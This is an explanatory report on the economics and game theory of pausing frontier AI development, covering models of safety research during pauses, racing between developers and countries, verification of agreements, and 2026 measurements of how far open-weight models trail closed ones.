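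Gan had no data from which to estimate how productive safety research is, so Gan treated the AI Futures Project's drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated the productivity needed to cause it. On that assumption, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether a year's delay would make AI much safer, because Gan assumed that it would. It is more useful for comparing kinds of delay under that assumption, and for testing what happens if the assumption is too optimistic. It also doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's six-week delay, because the modelled period has not begun. The median forecasts of AI Futures Project members for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

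### What a company does while it waits

In Gan's model, the effect of a pause depends heavily on who gets the compute. If all of it goes to customers, the company learns about safety at half its usual speed. If customers keep their 45% and capability researchers' share goes to safety research, bringing safety's total to 55%, the company learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. A 12-month pause, started on the best date for each case, lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63% in the first case and to about 20% in the second.

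The pause that is easiest for a regulator to enforce therefore loses more than three quarters of the benefit. This supports advocates who want safety work to continue during a pause, and it counts against a rule that only stops frontier training and lets companies keep selling their existing models.

Gan also compared the pauses with the AI Futures Project's other rules, adjusting each so that no capability arrived more than 12 months late. The table shows how many percentage points each rule took off the 75% chance of catastrophe. A negative number means the chance rose.

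| Rule | Fitted safety productivity | A quarter of that | Productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Pause, research compute to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Minimum shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |

Setting a minimum share of compute for safety research does about as well as the safety pause, although the company never stops developing AI. On these numbers, pacing can match a pause of the same length if safety research gets enough compute.

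The risk ceiling, which the AI Futures Project likes best, does badly at the fitted productivity and increases the risk if safety research is weak. In Gan's version, the company changes nothing until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there. It may spend many months at a moderate hazard, which can add up to more danger than a few months at a high one. Because the ceiling limits monthly rather than total risk, a company that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% chance of catastrophe.

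This is partly an artefact of how Gan's company behaves. A real company would anticipate the ceiling and could do more safety research beforehand. And if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research, the ceiling becomes the best rule in the table, because it delays development when that research is most productive. The choice of rule therefore depends on how much more safety researchers can learn from stronger models, which is also the question that Belrose and her critics disagreed on.

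Belrose's other claim, that alignment research also advances capabilities, matters less to the safety pause. If a fifth of safety compute also advanced capabilities, the pause would still lower the chance of catastrophe by 48.7 percentage points.

### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A government might want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that the country will keep its lead. To represent the second promise, Gan requires each capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan bases this limit on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. The company then has 30 months to reach the end of the period, which would take 18 months at full speed.

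Gan sets a ceiling on the hazard, the rate of catastrophe, of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. Because a hazard is a rate, it can be greater than 1, and at 2.82 the chance of getting through a month without a catastrophe would be about 6%. A hazard of 2.82 is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to get down to the ceiling.

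At the fitted productivity, a company that devoted all its compute to safety would need 2.9 months for each halving and 17.2 months in total (calculated from unrounded figures), which fits within the 30 allowed. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need 34.4 months and miss the deadline. Both promises could hold only if productivity were at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. At that minimum, a month of research at the usual share removes 4.8% of later hazard instead of 8.3%.

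The company cannot get around this limit by changing the order or timing of the work. In practice it needs a productivity higher than 0.57, because it also has to use some compute to develop the final model. If a government cannot rule out a productivity below 0.57, it has to loosen the ceiling, accept a longer delay or find a less dangerous way to build the model.

Nobody can say whether real safety research is above or below this line, because no one yet knows how much improvements in test scores, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiments, reduce the chance of losing control of AI.

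Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5% to 10%. Replacing the 75% starting risk with any of these estimates leaves the 0.57 unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the risk is 10% and a government keeps the original ceiling, that ceiling would be much easier to meet.

### Learn, then replay

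Gan also constructs a plan that keeps both promises. For 12 months the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance its capabilities. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, exactly a year late.

The plan relies on the company's compute quadrupling in a year, which lets it repeat its original capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety research until the final model is complete in month 30.

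The plan works if safety productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. At the fitted value, the plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At 69% of the fitted value, the risk under the plan is 8%, and the full-speed risk would be higher than 75%.

Gan estimates that customers would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over five years. Although customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, the loss is this small because compute and model quality grow so quickly that the later years account for most of the five-year value.

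Gan counts customers' losses but not the company's. In the model, compute doubles every six months regardless of the company's revenue, a 32-fold increase over 30 months. A company with no sales probably could not pay for that. The plan could still work with slower growth, because returns to safety research diminish so much that losing some compute would only slightly reduce what the company learns. But a company without revenue might be unable to keep even the compute it had, so a government that wanted this plan would probably have to fund it.

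A regulator with better evidence could choose a milder policy. If it could rule out safety productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose about half of their services in the first two years, but 4.1% over five years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8%. Measuring safety productivity would therefore have a large practical benefit, even if the research itself did not improve.

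The plan is most vulnerable if early safety research does not carry over to stronger models. If half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of the period, the plan needs productivity to be 1.07 times the fitted value, so it would fail even on the numbers Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's example.

### The jump after a pause

After a year's pause, compute has grown enough that a company can return to its old pace of capability progress with an eighth of its compute. People worry about a compute overhang because the company could instead give capability research the usual half and move much faster than before. In Gan's scenario, a company that does this after pausing for 12 months at the start finishes only 5.2 months late, because it passes through the whole capability range in about 11 months instead of 18.

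If safety research is productive, a company that speeds up after a pause to catch up loses part of the pause's safety benefit. In the model, a year-long safety pause near the start leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if the company then returns to its old pace, and about 20% if it catches up, because catching up leaves it fewer months to add to its safety knowledge before the most dangerous models arrive.

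If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company then moves quickly through the levels at which models are dangerous to operate. A pause that begins in month 15 raises the chance by 7.7 percentage points, because the company spends the year operating a model that is already dangerous. A pause that begins at month 12.8 leaves the chance unchanged.

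Gan's argument does not refute the overhang objection, because Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. Gan accepts that catching up after a pause could add risk if one large jump is more dangerous than several small steps.

The AI Futures Project also fears such a jump. It calls compute left unused under an international agreement "dry tinder" because it could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Its longer plan, *AI 2040*, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for this reason. The group thinks the problem matters less for a US-only pause, which it thinks could last about a year at most.

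The learn-then-replay plan avoids the jump by limiting capability research after the pause as well as during it. The later limits could be harder to enforce than the pause itself, because a company that has just paused for a year would have plenty of spare compute and a strong incentive to catch up with rivals that did not stop. Gan's model does not include rivals, so it cannot be used to estimate how strong that incentive would be.

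### Early or late

The AI Futures Project dislikes constant minimum shares partly because they provide most of the extra time early, while models are fairly weak. It would rather slow down late, when haste is more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. Supporters of the surgical pause that Alexander described make a similar argument.

In Gan's scenario, however, the best time for a one-year safety pause is the very beginning. Knowledge from an early pause helps protect against all later risks, and the first model is not very dangerous to operate. A late pause means operating a dangerous model for longer, when there is little risk left to prevent. After month 16.7, extra time for safety research adds more risk than it removes.

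Gan then tested two reasons for starting the pause later. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, it is still best to start at the beginning. If half of early knowledge loses its value, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. Waiting has a real benefit only if both happen. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. In a slower scenario, where the whole period lasts 36 months, waiting gains about six points.

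Safety productivity may rise by more than the threefold increase tested. Belrose and Amodei believed that alignment research could achieve little until models were strong enough to study. If productivity can rise that much within a few years, a later pause could be worth considerably more than Gan's figures suggest.

But in the fast scenario, three quarters of the danger from full-speed development comes in the last three months, so a government that waited for the ideal moment and missed it by a few months could lose most of the benefit of pausing. One that paused too early would give up only a few points. Since the ideal moment may be hard to recognise, it looks safer to pause too early than too late.

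### Safety research without a delay

A company can also move compute from serving customers to safety research, without slowing its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this would help in the same 18-month scenario. Capability research keeps its 50% of the compute, so new capabilities arrive on their original dates and the company loses none of its lead.

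Customers in this example lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or roughly two months' worth. If the company spreads this loss evenly, it can raise the share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 14.8%, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces this to 5% by the middle of the capability range, the chance falls to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

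Safety research is more worthwhile when done early because it protects against more of the later danger and customers lose less. At the start, the company has less compute and worse models, so each share of compute it withholds from customers is worth less to them.

The objection that rivals will gain in capability does not apply to this policy, but the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points, less than half as much as the year-long safety pause does. Even if customers gave up 69% of the value of their services over the period, the chance of catastrophe would still be 30%.

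If a company took compute from its customers, its country could still lose the advantage that Anthropic's *2028* paper attributed to wide use at home and abroad. Rivals would find it easier to win that advantage, even while the company's best model stayed ahead.

Gan finds that when capability research takes more than about 64% of a company's compute, the company should take some of the extra compute for safety from that research instead of taking it all from customers. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research may be below 64%. If it is above 64%, Anthropic could give up less for the same safety by accepting a slight delay. In Gan's main scenario, moving one percentage point of compute from capability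 research to safety postpones the end of the period by about three days.

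## Models of how rivals respond when one developer slows

Whether a company that pauses alone loses its lead depends on how its rivals respond. Researchers model this interaction as a game in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. They look for equilibria, sets of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its choice alone.

### A race with one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early game of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random, fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

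Unlike a single company, the teams also care who wins. Their enmity ranges from 0, when a team does not mind a rival succeeding, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

By cutting safety, a team improves its chance of winning but makes its AI more dangerous if it does win. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the level at which these effects balance:

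safety = range of capability / (enmity × number of teams)

If the result is greater than 1, they choose complete safety. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own carelessness.

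The race can become even more dangerous if all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up would not gain by going lower. At an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability, so a team with a lead of 0.1 faces a 90% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

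Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only the weaker teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The teams choose only once, so none of them can pause and restart. But the leader still decides how much of its lead to give up for safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. The model supports Anthropic's claim that a larger lead allows more caution. In the model, less hostility would have a similar effect. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead of 0.1 allows twice as much safety.

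Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, and participants also considered their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave the same way, a leader that pauses may at first reduce the pressure on its rivals to take risks, but it will face that pressure itself if they overtake it.

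### When two firms can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full-speed racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.

A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard generally grows with the frontier's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns:

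profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α is larger than β, so a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from equal progress by its rival. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together, as long as they survive.

In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, two equally capable firms on the threshold advance at speed g and face no danger. If they are somewhat above it, both pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader may slow down immediately to let it catch up, or race a little further first. If safety is far enough behind, the leader never slows down.

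The leader slows down without a regulator forcing it to, because a disaster would end its own profits and because it expects its rival to slow down too after drawing level. Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening that if either one stops, both will race forever.

The set of equilibria depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would have the same value as it actually does.

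| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The cutoffs reflect what firms give up by slowing from 1 to g. If both slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α, because it gains less from its own progress while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. A firm must therefore fear disaster more to slow down alone than to slow down with its rival.

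Between the cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9 (with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5). The leader starts on the threshold with a small lead. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader does best to slow down, and both firms stay safe. If the rival will always race, slowing down until it catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, because the leader would lose its lead for only a brief period of safety. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a unilateral slowdown if some expect rivals to follow and others expect them to race.

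Greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favour pacing. But if hazard grows in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, even very fast safety progress may not remove the racing equilibrium. When g is 0.99, for example, two racing firms move above the threshold very slowly, so a firm that slows down avoids little danger but also gives up little progress. The trade-off therefore changes much less than one might expect. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, sufficiently fast safety progress ends the racing equilibrium.

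The model assumes that the threshold keeps advancing at g whatever the firms do, so it cannot show whether safety would catch up during a pause. If Belrose is right that alignment research stalls without stronger models, g falls when the frontier stops advancing, and firms waiting for safety may wait indefinitely. But if a paused company moves its staff and chips to safety research, g could rise and the pause could end sooner.

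Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys its model, after a delay. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay, so Amodei's first step would make his second, an agreement between companies, easier to maintain.

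This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually increases danger. But the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to one another, so they use information about a rival's capability mainly to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win. Firms that can change speed also use information to check whether a rival has slowed down, which makes it safer for them to slow down too.

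### Commercial competition and shared danger

Racing companies have at least two reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together. Each wants to win customers from the others, and each bears only part of the harm that its own speed might cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these reasons by placing three competing companies in the same takeoff scenario as the single-company papers.

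In this model, three companies each devote 5% of their compute to safety research and choose a constant share to devote to capability research. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company that finishes a year before the other two has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the value of all three. When a company decides alone, it considers only its own third of the danger that its speed adds.

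| Situation | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, development takes 69 months instead of 18. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But this share depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. If the companies already count all the danger they add, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which closes only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%.

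Even that average depends on an assumption about how companies behave, so it doesn't measure how much commercial competition matters. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. In an alternative version of the model, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and removing it second closes 20%.

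In the same model, if one company alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. A voluntary promise to follow the rule would not last, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

In this model, when one of three companies slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. As in the earlier race model, the number of competitors also matters. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies and 81% with four.

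Better safety research can also encourage faster development. When every company gives 25% of its compute to safety, racing companies raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the chance would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed. The accord, which five AI developers and the chip company Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

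Companies could also stop racing if no one could get ahead. If all three companies published every capability finding immediately, they would share one frontier, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

### An illustration with two developers

A small example with invented numbers shows when a developer that pauses loses its lead and when a conditional pause can hold. Developer A leads, but B could reach A's present level in 12 months if A stopped. A is considering an 18-month pause. Each cell lists the outcome's value to A, then its value to B.

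| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A commits to an 18-month pause regardless of what B does, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. B therefore races and overtakes A after a year, leaving A with 0, which is worse than the 1 it would get if both raced. These payoffs would not apply to a six-month pause, because A would restart before B caught up and would keep a smaller lead.

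Now suppose that A pauses on condition that B does too, and will restart if it discovers B racing. B has reason to believe this threat, because A gets 1 by restarting and 0 by waiting. If the chance that A discovers a secret programme in time is p, B has no reason to cheat when:

3 ≥ (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 4)

This requires p to be at least one third. Even with imperfect inspections, the pause holds if each developer believes the other will comply and has at least a one-in-three chance of catching the other in time.

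Whether B complies also depends on how long inspectors have to find a secret programme before B catches up. Suppose B needs 12 months. If inspectors have a constant rate of discovery and take 20 months on average to find a programme, their chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−12/20), or 45%, and B complies. If B could catch up in six months, the chance would be only 26%, and B would race. With these payoffs and this rate of discovery, B complies only if it would take at least 8.1 months to catch up.

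B's preferences matter as much as the inspections. If racing while A paused were worth 2 to B instead of 4, B would prefer to pause as long as it trusted A to pause too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right, models that assume both countries are determined to race make cooperation look harder than it is.

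### Why an agreement between countries may expire

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a similar game between two countries. The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from what it learns from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. Gan calculates the 81% from assumed lead and catch-up times rather than measuring it.

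If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but each country's compute keeps growing, so a secret programme started later can advance faster. The follower could catch up in 12 months if it started such a programme at the beginning of the pause, in 8.6 months if it started after a year, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years. An observer who looked only at the countries' best models would miss this change.

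As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to discover cheating in time. Each will pay for it only while the agreement, after monitoring costs, is better than a race. In Gan's main example, the agreement is no longer better once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, so a planned 36-month pause can hold until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to start.

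The agreement does not guarantee security even while it holds. At the start, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected. A government that feared an irrational or badly informed rival would want much better monitoring than the model requires.

Amodei's combination of pacing and chip controls can make an agreement easier or harder to sustain in this game. A follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the main example's monitoring costs. But if the leader also expects to gain more control from a race, the follower gets less from an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. When the leader's expected share of control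 rises from 50% to 55%, the last date on which the agreement can hold falls from month 18.9 to 10.8.

If the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify that it does, a pause becomes more valuable to both countries and can hold longer, until month 25.5. Slower growth in compute would also help, which is a reason to limit new chips during a pause, not just how chips are used.

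In Gan's scenario, the leader can also get most of the benefit of a short pause without an agreement. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. An agreement allows a longer pause, since a leader that stops alone for more than a year falls behind. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7%.

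All four figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish developing expert-level AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI too. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

A leader that falls behind can also regain its position. If the leader waits for the full 36 months while the follower races, the follower overtakes it but no longer has a more advanced developer to learn from. The follower's research then proceeds at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, so the leader still finishes first after it restarts. The leader permanently loses its position only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something decisive, such as attacking the leader's infrastructure.

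Competition from another country also changes which way of slowing down looks best. A monthly risk ceiling makes the leader's models somewhat safer, but if the follower races, the ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. This is because the ceiling slows the leader late in development, when a follower with very capable models and fewer safeguards can catch up.

Gan's dates are much less reliable than the direction of the results. In the main example, the countries believe the risks are lower than those in the catastrophe scenario. If they instead expect the risks in that scenario, an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a secret advance, and the follower would know that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart.

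## How far behind rivals are in capability and safety practice

Whether a leader can pause development without losing its lead depends on how far behind its followers are and how quickly they would catch up. Several organisations measured the gap in 2026. How long it would take to close is much less certain, because no leading country has yet paused.

Most of the measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). But OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

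### The measured gap

Testers usually find the earliest closed model that did as well as a new open-weight one, then count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months.

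For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so an estimated gap of a few months is imprecise.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months through most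 of 2025, so open-weight models had gained ground on these tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of skills. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. A few months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

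The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compares models by performance rather than by date. Qi reports that the 2026 edition put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and that models from the two countries had traded the lead on various benchmarks since early 2025.

The newest estimate, from October, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. It comes from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

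| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and closed models, many skills | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, many skills | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, many skills | About 8 months |
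| Stanford AI Index, from Qi | Top US and Chinese models | 2.7% in performance |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far a single model trails the frontier can vary with the source and the test. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 Pro three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, while CAISI estimated eight months. On AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a model five months older. In the simulated network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released.

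The choice of benchmark explains a good deal of this. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that is public, so developers can practise on it or accidentally include it in their training data. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

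Private tests can also exaggerate the gap if testers run an open-weight model through an outside company that serves it badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

Easy benchmarks also fail to show which model is ahead once every leading model scores close to 100%. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, slightly above the 97.1% of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model overall. A small percentage gap like the one in the Stanford index is therefore compatible with a lead of several months.

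Counting months can understate the gap, because a follower may match an older model while the newest one is much further ahead. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on another general index. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The 3.4 months do not include the time open-weight developers would need to gain those nine points. AISI similarly warns that its own results cannot show whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

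Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3, which rivalled the newest American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

Yet Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 such flaws, against their average of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on none. CAISI warns that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' because it rests on this benchmark alone. Even so, the result gives no reason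 to think that Amodei overstated the gap.

The estimates also disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrower than it was in 2025, while Epoch AI found a slightly wider gap across many skills. All the estimates leave out models that companies use only internally, which matter a great deal for a pause. If American companies' internal models are much better than the ones they sell, their true lead is longer than release dates suggest.

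A developer that is behind can also compete without closing the capability gap. AISI estimated that one long hacking run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### From a lead to a catch-up time

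Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It is longer than the lead if the follower also slows down:

catch-up time = lead / follower's relative speed

Relative speed is the follower's speed during the pause as a fraction of the leader's speed before it. A follower that is six months behind and moves at half the leader's former pace needs 6 / 0.5, or 12, months to catch up. It would need six months at the leader's full former pace and 24 months at a quarter of that pace.

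The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. On these estimates, China would advance at between a third and two thirds of the present American pace. The group attributes the difference between the lead and the catch-up time to how much Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. Its estimate of the lead is close to the measured gaps, but the one-year figure is a judgement, and most estimates of how long the United States could safely pause depend on that figure.

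The assumed speed of followers matters less for short pauses. If all American developers stopped for six weeks, a follower moving at half speed would gain three weeks on them, and one moving at full speed would gain six. Neither would erase a four-month lead. A nine-month pause would be much riskier, since a follower six months behind would overtake them at full speed but would still be behind at half speed.

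An American company that pauses alone has much less time, because its closest rivals are other American companies. In April 2026 Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158.2. If 8 points correspond to four months, this gap is about one month, which is smaller than the uncertainty. The comparison leaves out models that were not on general sale, such as Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic paused for several months, OpenAI would probably overtake it well before any Chinese developer did.

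### Whether followers would slow down too

The expectation that China would slow down is based on its developers' dependence on American work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed close behind them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Developers with little compute can keep up by inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that they invent methods faster than the leaders, because testing new ideas also takes compute.

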